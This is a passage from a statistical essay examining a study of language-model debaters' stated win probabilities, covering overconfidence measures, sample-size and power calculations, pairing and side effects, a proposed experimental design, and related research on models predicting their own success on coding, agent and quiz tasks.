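Comparing the two sides' stated probabilities can be more informative than looking at either one alone, because each side may know something the other doesn't. In the earlier example, debaters see only whether their own speech is good or bad, and a debater with a good speech correctly states 75%. If its opponent states 25%, the opponent must have a bad speech. A good speech always beats a bad one in this example, so an observer who sees both numbers can predict the winner with certainty.

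When two debaters have read the same transcript but give different win probabilities that don't add up to 100%, the gap between the probabilities mostly reflects how optimistic each debater is. This was largely the case by the closing speeches of the main experiment, so the opening probabilities may be a better place to look for private knowledge, even though debaters state them before reading anything from the other side.

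Many debates would not show whether the more confident side won, because both sides stated the same confidence. The published averages for opening confidence are consistent with the models almost always answering in multiples of five. If they did, and the two sides' answers were independent, the observed standard deviation of about eight points would produce a tie in roughly one debate in six.

### What the final version says about confident models

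Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's scale, type or benchmark results. In the cross-model debates, the small distilled DeepSeek model gave the highest average opening estimate of its chance of winning, but QwQ-32B was less than half a point behind. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of its maker's cheaper models, gave the lowest.

This is weak evidence about winning. With only ten models, only a very strong link would be detectable. Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model gets answers right, and a model can be good at that without being good at persuading a judge. Because the final version does not use the verdicts, "overconfidence" in this comparison presumably means how far the stated win probabilities were above 50%, with no adjustment for how often each model won.

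That adjustment would create another problem, because average overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the win rate. A model that wins less is therefore more overconfident unless its stated confidence is correspondingly lower. If ten models all state 73% and win between 30% and 70% of their debates, their overconfidence ranges from 3 to 43 points and has a correlation of exactly −1 with their win rate, even though their confidence is unrelated to winning.

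A more confident model can win more often and also be less overconfident. Suppose one model states a 65% chance of winning and wins 30% of its debates, while another states 85% and wins 70%. The second model is more confident and wins more, but it is overconfident by only 15 percentage points, compared with 35 for the first. A headline such as "overconfident models lose more debates" would be true of these two models, but readers could easily take it to mean that models stating lower probabilities win more.

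*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on ordinary tests. In this preregistered study, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average across a range of tasks. They were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy does.

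Much of the difficulty of a debate comes from the opponent. If a model faces stronger opponents and does not lower its stated win probabilities enough, it will look more overconfident than a model that states its confidence in the same way but faces weaker opponents. Debaters can't all have weaker opponents, because the weaker side in a debate faces a stronger one. An analyst should therefore examine how winning relates to the stated probability itself and report overconfidence separately.

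### Pairing models by their records

The choice of opponents is a particular concern in the main experiment, because Prasad and Nguyen chose some pairings partly by win–loss record. If models mostly debate opponents of similar skill, their win rates move towards 50%, and a real relation between confidence and skill becomes harder to see.

Suppose four models are ranked by strength, and each beats the next one down two times out of three, or at odds of 2 to 1. The odds are 4 to 1 against the model two places down, and 8 to 1 for the top model against the bottom one. Suppose also that the weaker a model is, the more confident it is. The table gives the models' expected win rates under two schedules. In the first, every model debates every other equally often. In the second, the organisers pair only the top two with each other and the bottom two with each other.

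| Model | States on average | Win rate against all | Win rate in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 65% | 79% | 67% |
| Second | 70% | 60% | 33% |
| Third | 75% | 40% | 67% |
| Weakest | 80% | 21% | 33% |

The correlation between stated confidence and win rate is almost exactly −1 when every model debates every other, but −0.45 in the matched pairs. The third-best model has twice the win rate of the second-best in those pairs, only because it had an easier opponent. Prasad and Nguyen's matching was partial, so it would distort their win rates less, but any relationship calculated from their raw win rates probably understates the true one.

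They also used some measure of calibration to choose pairs. How this would affect the results depends on details the paper does not give. If they paired models with similar average stated confidence, fewer debates would have a clearly more confident side. If they paired models with similar overconfidence, they were partly matching by win rate again, since a low win rate raises overconfidence.

In their 2025 study of debaters' beliefs, Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having every pair of models debate, with each model arguing both stances. They then gave each model a rating similar to a chess player's Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other, and the researchers chose the ratings whose predictions best fit the actual verdicts. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than a win over a weak one.

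Ratings can also correct for uneven pairings after the debates, provided that the models are connected through shared opponents. In the matched pairs above, no verdict links the top two models with the bottom two, so ratings could not show that the second model is better than the third. For the sixty cross-model debates, an analyst could add the difference between the two stated win probabilities to a rating model and estimate whether it helps predict the verdict after accounting for skill. But with ten ratings to estimate from sixty verdicts, there would be little information left to estimate the effect of confidence.

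### The side a model argues

The Opposition won 43 of the 60 cross-model debates, an advantage that can hide differences in skill. Suppose a strong model would beat a weak one 70% of the time before a neutral jury, and that the jury in these debates would favor the Opposition 72% of the time when the models are equally skilled. If the odds for these two advantages multiply, the strong model wins about 86% of its debates as Opposition but only 48% as Proposition. Its average win rate across the two sides falls from 70% to 67%. If the jury always chose the Opposition, that average would fall to 50%, and the results would show no difference in skill.

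The side can also create a relation between confidence and winning, or reverse one, if debaters tend to be more confident on one side. This matters because the models' numbers varied so little. At a win rate of 50%, the mean number in won debates minus the mean in lost debates equals

4 × *k* × *v*,

where *v* is the variance of the stated numbers, written as fractions, and *k* is how much the win rate rises for each point of stated probability. With a standard deviation of eight points, *v* is 0.0064. Even if every ten points of confidence went with five points of win rate (*k* = 0.5), the numbers in won debates would average only 1.3 points more than those in lost debates.

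A small difference in stated confidence between the sides would cancel that gap. If the models stated win probabilities three points higher as Proposition than as Opposition, the mean in won debates would fall by 1.3 points relative to the mean in lost debates, because the Proposition won only 17 times. Debaters who could tell their good debates from their bad ones would then appear unable to. If the models instead stated probabilities three points higher as Opposition, the apparent gap would double. The published averages combine both sides, so they don't show whether confidence differed by side.

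The self-debates are a cleaner test of whether a model knows when it is winning. Both debaters are the same model, so a difference in skill, a lucky draw or one model's habit of stating high numbers cannot explain which side is more confident. That leaves only the advantage of arguing a particular side, which an analyst can estimate from the verdicts. Prasad and Nguyen's jury did not judge the self-debates, but judges could still read the sixty transcripts from the plain condition and pick winners.

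Gemini 2.0 Flash would be the most interesting case because its opening estimates in those debates had a standard deviation of 27 points, compared with eight for all the models in the cross-model debates. By the formula above, the same modest relation between confidence and winning would produce a gap of about 15 points between its confidence in debates it won and in debates it lost. It may have given very low estimates in debates it was going to lose, or those estimates may have been erratic. Nobody has published the verdicts needed to determine which.

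Research outside debate gives some reason to expect that a given model wins more often when it is more confident. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that all the models they tested were overconfident about succeeding at tasks, but that most could predict their successes better than chance. Those models resembled the imaginary debater B, whose numbers are too high but in the right order. In a debate, a model must also predict its opponent and the judge's taste, so the same ability may not carry over.

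### Student debaters

A close version of the missing test exists for people. In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, Meer and Van Wesep compared US university debaters' predictions of success with the results of their debate rounds. The students' forecasts averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

Meer and Van Wesep tested a theory that the economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite proposed in 2004. In that theory, confidence makes people perform better, so some overconfidence is worth having even though it leads to worse decisions about what to attempt. One implication is that experience should make people's predictions more accurate without removing their bias.

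Meer and Van Wesep measured students' overconfidence as the average of the stated probability minus the outcome, and their accuracy as the average square of that difference, known as the Brier score. The students remained overconfident as they gained experience, but their predictions became more accurate. Prasad and Nguyen describe the improvement as limited.

So in people, at least, bias and accuracy can come apart. An experienced debater may be as optimistic as a novice and still give more useful numbers. But better accuracy does not necessarily mean better discrimination. If a group wins half its debates, its Brier score is

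(average overconfidence)² + 0.25 + *v* × (1 − 2*k*),

with *v* and *k* as before. If the bias stays the same, the score can improve because the numbers track the results more closely, which raises *k*. When *k* is below one half, it can also improve merely because the debaters vary their numbers less.

This matters because the students' predictions vary widely. A debater who says 65% every time and wins half the time has a Brier score of about 0.27. One who also wins half the time, but whose predictions average 65% with a standard deviation of 35 points and are unrelated to the results, scores about 0.40. The second debater could lower their score a great deal by saying 65% every time, without getting any better at recognising a winning debate. Separating the two kinds of improvement would require the average prediction in won and lost rounds at each level of experience.

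The models in the cross-model debates came close to always giving the same number. This narrow spread does them almost no harm when it is uninformative, but it also limits how much their confidence can differ between wins and losses. If each extra ten points of confidence went with five more points of win rate for both groups, the students' predictions would average about 25 points higher in won rounds than in lost ones, compared with 1.3 points for the models. Language models don't always stay within this narrow range. The two models in *CRAwDAD* rarely stated a confidence between 65% and 80%, where most of the opening numbers in the cross-model debates lay.

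Meer and Van Wesep take their results as support for the view that overconfidence persists because it is beneficial. The support is indirect, because the same pattern would appear if students learned to recognise strong opponents but kept a general optimism that did not improve their performance. To show that confidence helps, an experimenter would have to raise some debaters' confidence and see whether they won more.

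The theory also fits debate poorly, because every win is someone else's loss. If confidence adds five percentage points to a debater's chance of winning against an unsure opponent, two equally confident debaters lose that advantage and each have a 50% chance again. Each has a reason to stay confident as long as the other does, but together they win no more debates than two unsure debaters would.

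### Private confidence and visible confidence

The judges in the main experiment never saw the models' private win probabilities, so the numbers themselves could not have influenced the verdicts, even if a model that stated 85% won more often than one that stated 65%. This makes a future comparison of confidence and outcomes easier to interpret than one with human debaters, whose confidence shows in their voice and manner.

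A stated estimate could still affect the outcome indirectly. If the estimate stays in the debater's conversation, a debater that stated 85% after its opening may write a bolder or less careful rebuttal. The closing estimate comes after the last speech, so it cannot affect anything the judges read. An experimenter could prevent the effect in earlier rounds by asking for the estimate in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the debater writes its next speech without seeing it.

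Higher confidence does seem to go with persuasion when the other model can see it. In *CRAwDAD*, where two models debate to agree on an answer, both were more likely to be persuaded by arguments that came with higher confidence. *CRAwDAD* notes that the more confident criticisms may have been better arguments, or the models may have responded directly to the confidence number. Showing models the same argument with different confidence numbers would separate these explanations.

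Human raters recruited by Belluzzo and colleagues thought Llama 3.1 405B sounded more confident than its human opponents, yet it won only about half the time. The raters scored how confident the speeches appeared, and nobody asked the model for its chance of winning. The result also doesn't show that sounding confident made no difference, because the model could have gained votes that way and lost as many through other weaknesses.

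Confidence can also be measured by the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, or part of a word, as it writes. *The Confident Liar* (2026) examines whether debaters that write with higher probabilities produce arguments that a model judge rates more highly, and whether a mismatch between the probabilities and the ratings could help diagnose failures in debate systems. These probabilities measure how predictable the wording is to the model. A stock phrase has a high probability in winning and losing speeches alike, so a result about word probabilities would not show whether models that state a higher chance of winning win more often.

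An experimenter could measure how much seeing the debaters' stated win probabilities influences judges by giving two panels the same transcripts and showing the probabilities to only one. The other panel's verdicts would show whether the probabilities predict who wins. If the more confident side won more often with the panel that saw the probabilities, the difference would be the effect of showing them.

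## What a few dozen debates can and cannot establish

With every stated win probability and verdict from the sixty cross-model debates, an analyst would have more than enough data to confirm that the debaters were overconfident on average. But each model's own calibration would remain very uncertain, and the analyst probably couldn't tell whether debaters won more often when they were more confident, because the stated probabilities varied so little.

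### Average overconfidence

The 23-point excess in the opening win probabilities can be calculated directly for the sixty debates, so a statistical test matters only for claims about further debates.

Prasad and Nguyen used a t-test, which divides the excess by its standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the average over endless repetitions. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, so

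*t* = 22.92 / (7.93 / √120) ≈ 31.7.

A value above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce a result this large less than 5% of the time.

This calculation treats the 120 numbers as independent, but about twelve came from each model, and numbers from the same model tend to be similar. A stricter test uses only the ten model means. They have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which gives a standard error of 1.56 and a *t* of 14.8. To allow for similarities between models from the same company, we can average each company's two models, which leaves five observations and still gives a *t* of about 11. A *t* that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

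The standard error roughly doubles when the model is the unit of analysis. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found similar increases in ordinary language-model tests with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading-comprehension test, the standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping.

The ten means give a 95% interval of 69.5 to 76.5 for the average opening number. The interval accounts for variation between models but not between procedures, and the unexplained average of 49.7 in the four-round variant lies far outside it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that variation from prompt wording or the choice of judge does not shrink as the number of items grows, so an interval that ignores it becomes more misleading in larger samples. The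 overconfidence is well established for the three-round procedure, but a hundred more debates with the same prompts would not show how far it extends to other procedures.

### One model's calibration

A single model's win rate can differ from 50%, so the analyst has to estimate it from about twelve verdicts. If a model wins six of twelve debates, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is 21% to 79%. If its stated win probability averaged 75%, it could be anywhere from 54 points overconfident to 4 points underconfident.

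With only a few dozen debates, the choice of formula for the confidence interval matters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, its intervals were usually too narrow, and even with 100 items the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation fails badly when the observed win rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If a model won all twelve of its debates, the normal approximation would put the true win rate at exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, would give 76% to 100%.

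For six wins in twelve, the Wilson interval is 25.4% to 74.6%, which just excludes 75%, but the wider exact interval includes it. A conclusion that depends on the choice of interval deserves little weight.

If a model says it has a 75% chance of winning each of twelve debates, and that estimate is correct, it will still win six or fewer about 5% of the time. Six wins would therefore be a reason to suspect overconfidence, but an analyst who looked at several models would expect one with accurate estimates to do this badly by chance now and then.

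A test on only twelve debates is also likely to miss real overconfidence. If a model states a 75% chance of winning but its true win rate is 50%, an exact test at the 5% level would detect the difference in only 39% of such samples. Researchers usually aim for a detection rate, or power, of 80%. To reach that with twelve debates, the model's true win rate would have to be about 35%, 40 points below its stated probability.

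The number of debates needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)))² / (*p* − *w*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *w* the true win rate, both as fractions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a model that states 75% and wins 50%, *n* is about 26, or 30 with an exact test. For one that states 60% and wins 50%, it is about 190. The gap appears squared in the denominator, so a gap less than half as large takes about seven times as many debates.

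*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that evaluators report their sample size as a fraction of the size they need. Each model in the main experiment had a little under half of the debates needed to detect a 25-point gap, and about 6% of those needed for a 10-point gap. The paper also reports that a plausible-looking correction for paired data made three of the five standard power calculators it examined understate the required sample by half. In a debate study, an analyst could make an error of the same size by entering the number of appearances instead of debates.

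### The relation between confidence and winning

It is hardest to tell whether a debater wins more often when it states a higher win probability, mainly because the debaters stated nearly the same probability every time.

Take the best case for them, in which the stated numbers track the true chances exactly apart from a constant excess. A debater that says 83% then has a 60% chance, and one that says 63% has a 40% chance. In general, the correlation between a stated number and its verdict is

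*r* = 2 × *k* × *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the stated numbers as a fraction and *k*, as before, is the rise in win rate for each point of stated probability. The factor of 2 appears because a verdict that is equally likely to be a win or a loss has a standard deviation of one half. With *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.079, the correlation is only 0.16. Most of the variation in verdicts is luck, or at least comes from something other than the narrow differences that the numbers express.

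Detecting a correlation of 0.16 with 80% power takes about 310 independent debates, with one stated win probability from each. The next table repeats the calculation for other published standard deviations. The last column assumes the win rate rises by only half a point for each point of stated probability (*k* = 0.5).

| Stated numbers | Standard deviation | Correlation if *k* = 1 | Debates needed | Debates needed if *k* = 0.5 |
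|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, cross-model openings | 3.7 points | 0.07 | 1,440 | 5,800 |
| All cross-model openings | 7.9 points | 0.16 | 310 | 1,250 |
| All cross-model closings | 10.1 points | 0.20 | 190 | 770 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, self-debate openings | 27 points | 0.54 | 25 | 105 |
| US student debaters | 35 points | 0.70 | 14 | 61 |

Studying GPT-4o mini would take about a hundred times as many debates as studying a group of students whose stated win probabilities were equally informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash debated itself only six times in the plain condition. Its estimates vary unusually widely, so if they really followed its chances of winning, 25 such debates would be enough to show it, and they would be cheap to run.

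The estimate of 310 debates is also too low for testing whether a given model is more likely to win when it is more confident than usual. Part of the eight-point spread comes from differences between models, since some state higher probabilities than others in every debate. Within a single model, the standard deviation averaged about 6.6 points. With that smaller spread, the test would need about 440 debates, even if the stated probabilities matched the true chances exactly.

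A small sample can easily produce a correlation with the wrong sign. With *k* = 1 and one stated probability from each debate, the sample correlation between confidence and winning would be negative about 11% of the time with sixty debates and about 30% of the time with twelve. If the stated probabilities were half as informative, these figures would rise to 27% and 40%. So a finding that more confident models lost more often would, in a sample this small, be weak evidence that their confidence was misleading.

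*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) examines a related danger, that a statistically significant result from a small, noisy study may have the wrong sign or be far too large. Its error rates apply only to significant results, so they differ from the percentages above. With sixty debates, a correlation has to exceed 0.25 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.16, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.6 times the true value, and the average one is about twice the true value. Under 1% of significant results would have the wrong sign. With twelve debates, the threshold is 0.58, more than three times the true value, and roughly one significant result in ten would have the wrong sign.

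Even a large sample can mislead if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin re-examine a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents appeared eight percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Other research suggests that any real difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference about eightfold.

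A nonsignificant result would be just as hard to interpret. If the sixty debates gave a correlation of zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.25 to 0.25. That range includes both the 0.16 expected if debaters' stated probabilities tracked their chances perfectly and the −0.16 expected if they were exactly backwards.

Psychologists have run into the same problem with small samples. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) describe a survey in which the correlation between two personality scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. They simulated many such studies and recommend about 250 observations before treating a typical correlation as stable, meaning that the estimate stays within about 0.1 of the true value. If the true correlation is 0.16, a stable estimate could still be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.26.

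Comparing models instead of debates reduces the sample to ten. A correlation between the models' average confidence and their win rates would have to exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Even a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of −0.19 to 0.86.

Luck in the win rates makes a relation between confidence and skill even harder to detect. With twelve debates per model, luck alone gives the win rates a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, even a perfect relation would appear as a correlation of about 0.65, barely above the threshold.

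### Two statements and one verdict

Sixty debates provide 120 stated win probabilities but only sixty outcomes, because if the Proposition wins, the Opposition loses, so they are not 120 independent observations. How much the second probability in each debate adds depends on how it relates to the first.

If both debaters tracked the same underlying odds and overstated their own chances by the same fixed amount, one debater's stated probability would determine the other's. Whenever the Proposition stated 83%, for example, the Opposition would state 63%, which would add no new information. A test that treated all 120 observations as independent would then show a relation where none existed about 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

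If the two sides' stated win probabilities are unrelated, the analyst can use the difference between them to predict the verdict, and in the best case would need about 155 debates instead of 310.

The published closing numbers look closer to this second case. Debaters stated more than 75% in 93 of 120 appearances. If the two sides' numbers were unrelated, both sides should have stated more than 75% in about 36 of the sixty debates, and they did in 37. The existing records would then have about 41% power to detect fully informative numbers, compared with 23% for one number per debate, so the experiment would still miss the relation more often than not. The chance of a wrong sign would fall to about 4%.

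An analyst can avoid assuming either case by resampling. The analyst draws sixty debates at random from the original sixty, with repeats, keeping both sides of each debate together, and recalculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times produces a spread of results that shows the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions rather than single wordings in a test that words each question in several ways.

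### Six motions

Running more debates on the same six motions would not show what happens on other motions. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the evaluator might have drawn different questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

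The Opposition, for example, won 43 of the sixty debates. If the debates were independent, the Wilson interval for its win rate would be 59% to 81%. But some motions may be easier to oppose than others. If verdicts on the same motion had a correlation of 0.2, then with ten debates per motion, the sixty debates would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 50% to 86%. The data would still show that the Opposition did well on these motions under this jury, but they would be weak evidence that it has an advantage on policy motions in general.

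With only six motions, the 95% interval for the average over all possible motions would extend at least about one standard deviation of the variation between motions on either side of the estimate, however many debates the organisers ran on each motion. If the Opposition's true win rate had a standard deviation of 15 points across motions, the margin would be at least about 16 points.

Standard corrections for grouped data don't solve this. Miller recommends cluster-adjusted standard errors, which work well with hundreds of clusters. But when Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests, the adjusted intervals were still too narrow. Only a model that estimated how much the clusters varied, and carried that uncertainty into the result, gave intervals of the right width.

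Prasad and Nguyen report that their six AI judges split on 80% of the debates about voting rights in social media companies and 50% of those about space programmes, a difference they attribute to the complexity of the topics. If each motion had about ten debates, that is eight splits against five. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time between two motions chosen in advance, and more often between the highest and lowest of six motions.

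### Calibration curves from small groups

With only a few dozen debates, a reliability diagram, which plots win rates against stated probabilities, would mostly show noise.

A perfectly calibrated debater will appear worse calibrated when its debates are split into smaller groups. If it has a 70% chance of winning each of twelve debates, its observed win rate across all twelve will differ from 70% by an average of 11 percentage points through luck alone. The average difference within each group rises to 19 points with three groups of four and 29 points with six groups of two.

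Larger groups cause a different problem, because opposite errors inside a group can cancel. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes a classifier whose predictions with a confidence of 90% or more had an average error of only about 2%. Most of these predictions had a confidence close to 100% and little error, which hid a large error among those between 90% and 96%. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the choice of group size as a trade-off between variance and bias that researchers have to settle for each problem.

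Pooling all ten models helps less than it might seem. If thirty debaters said 70% and thirty said 75%, and the second group's true chance of winning was five percentage points higher, that group would still have the lower observed win rate in about one comparison in three. A curve through several such groups would probably dip somewhere by chance, and a reader could easily mistake the dip for a range in which more confident debaters really do win less often.

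The method of Dimitriadis and colleagues chooses the groups automatically, which makes the diagram more stable. But because it preserves the order of the forecasts, the curve cannot show an inverse relation between forecasts and outcomes. A straight line is a better summary for a few dozen debates. Its slope estimates *k*, its height shows the average excess, and the analyst can give an interval for each.

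### An adequate design

Ten models form 45 pairs. If each pair debated ten motions, with each model arguing both sides of every motion, there would be 900 debates, 180 of them involving any given model. That is nearly enough to detect a 10-point gap between one model's stated win probabilities and its win rate. The organisers could draw the motions at random from a pool of ninety, so that each was used in about ten debates.

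Experiments of this size are practical. Carro and colleagues ran 12 simultaneous debates on each of 145 questions in their 2025 study, or 1,740 in all. Asking each debater to estimate its chance of winning would let a design like theirs test calibration.

If 45 pairs are too many, the organisers should choose among them at random. In the main experiment, later pairings depended first on wins minus losses and then on what Prasad and Nguyen call the "confidence margin". A lucky early verdict could therefore change a model's later opponents, so the debates were not independent even if the judges were. Random pairing also produces more uneven contests, which give a well-informed debater reason to vary its stated win probabilities. If the standard deviation of those probabilities doubled from 8 to 16 points and they remained equally informative, the study would need about a quarter as many debates.

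Several judges should read each debate independently. If any two judges agree on 74% of debates, as the human reviewers in an earlier study did, a little over half of the variation in single votes comes from differences between judges on the same debate. Averaging votes reduces this part of the variation. Using the average of five votes as the outcome would lower the number of debates needed for fully informative numbers from 310 to about 180. Even an unlimited number of judges could not lower it much below 150, because the rest of the variation comes from the debates themselves.

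Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports a similar pattern in comparisons of models on ordinary tests. The noise from a model answering the same question differently each time is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers to each question can add a lot of statistical power.

If the judges are models, they should be different from one another. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination, with eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

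One group of debaters should state their win probabilities under a proper scoring rule, such as a small reward based on the Brier score of the final probability. A second group should state theirs without a scoring rule.

The organisers should also publish their analysis plan before seeing any verdicts. There are three rounds of stated win probabilities and three ways to relate them to winning (between models, within a model and between opponents). If these gave nine independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 37%. Trying different judges and different groupings for the calibration curve would raise that chance further. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data, in which 31% of the hypotheses led to wrong conclusions when the researchers varied the model or prompt.

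The plan should name the smallest relation that would matter in practice. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* criticises Gelman and Carlin's error rates as a guide to designing studies and recommends testing against a minimum effect instead. For debates, the minimum might be a rise of three points in the win rate for every ten points of stated confidence. An interval entirely below that minimum would show that stated confidence is of little use for predicting verdicts, which is much more informative than failing to find a significant relation.

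*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method that includes two further checks, one comparison where no true effect exists and one where the effect is known. A debate study could run the first check by shuffling the verdicts between debates, after which the analysis should find no relation between stated probabilities and verdicts. For the second, the organisers could withhold one debater's rebuttal from the transcript and tell both debaters. If their stated probabilities still did not change, the problem would lie with the debaters or the request for a probability, and more debates would not fix it.

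Generating 900 debates would cost about $50 at the main experiment's prices, though current frontier models would cost more. Five human ratings of each debate, at $4.50 a rating, would cost about $20,000 plus fees. Using one stated win probability from each debate, and without allowing for similarities between debates on the same motion, the 900 debates would have 80% power to detect an average rise of a little over five percentage points in a model's share of the votes for every ten points of added confidence. Each model would have only 180 debates, too few to settle the question for that model alone, which would take roughly 260 even if its stated probabilities matched its chances of winning exactly.

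## How models predict their own success outside debate

Researchers have compared models' stated confidence with their results on coding tasks, quizzes and forecasts. In most of these tests, a program or an answer key determines the outcome, and each model attempts hundreds of tasks instead of a dozen debates. Every model could in principle succeed at every task, so an average confidence above 50% isn't necessarily too high. Researchers have to compare it with a measured success rate.

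### Software tasks

In the first of three programming experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

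In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one at a time. Accepting an offer earned the model a dollar if it solved the task and lost it a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and they ran 512 of these nine-offer sequences. The models could see how their earlier attempts had turned out, but even at the ninth offer, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the offers and made a growing profit, although its estimates fell only a little. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many, and its profit stayed near zero.

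Given their estimates, the models decided roughly as a rational person who dislikes risk would. This is better evidence that stated confidence guides choices than Pal and colleagues found, since models in their tests often bet against their stated confidence. The results may differ because the work offers involved no market odds, which a model can misread.

The third experiment is the closest to a debate, because the models revised their estimates as they worked. Five OpenAI and five Claude models attempted 499 software problems, taking up to 70 actions on each, such as running a program. After every action, the model stated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

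The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they eventually solved than on tasks they eventually failed. Their estimates therefore got better at first at separating successes from failures (discrimination), even as average confidence moved further from the true success rate. Confidence on the failed tasks later caught up, and discrimination fell below its starting level. A similar pattern could be present in the debates, where average confidence also rose, so an analyst who has the verdicts should measure discrimination after each speech, not only after the last.

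Confidence can fall during long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions) had an average confidence of 77% halfway through, but succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, still more than twice their success rate.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Estimates made before starting a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. A debater's closing estimate may likewise be no more informative than its opening one, despite the extra evidence. The best-calibrated estimates came from a prompt that asked agents to look for bugs during the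 review. This resembles the prompt that asked debaters how their opponent could win, which reduced escalation to three points.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their final scores on average, but by less when they had more information about the task. Debaters in the main experiment did not know which models would judge them, so telling them might reduce their overconfidence too.

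### Estimates before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in five studies. In the first two, both groups forecast American football results and Academy Award winners. In the other three, they estimated their scores before and after the task, much as debaters gave opening and closing estimates.

In one study, 164 people and two chatbots tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. In another, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 difficult trivia questions. In the last, 110 people and four chatbots answered 30 questions about an unnamed university. Each chatbot repeated the sketch task 30 times and each quiz 100 times.

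| Task | Participant | Predicted before | Estimated after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
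| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 17.5 | 14.1 |

People lowered their estimates after all three tasks, while the chatbots raised theirs in eight of ten cases, although GPT-4o's two increases were tiny. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's article about the research, Bittel writes that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations, but the trivia results don't fit that summary. People had predicted their trivia score almost exactly, then lowered their estimate to 9.7, below the 11 they could expect from guessing. Both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their true scores.

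Gemini 1.5 Flash identified fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14 in 20. Even so, it usually gave higher confidence to its correct guesses than to its wrong ones, with a C-statistic of 0.74, close to ChatGPT-4's 0.76. This figure is uncertain because the model made so few correct guesses (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.85), but it shows that a model's confidence can be far too high overall and still help distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. On the two quizzes, the chatbots' C-statistics ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so a model whose confidence is useful in this way on one task may not do as well on another.

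### Hard and easy tests

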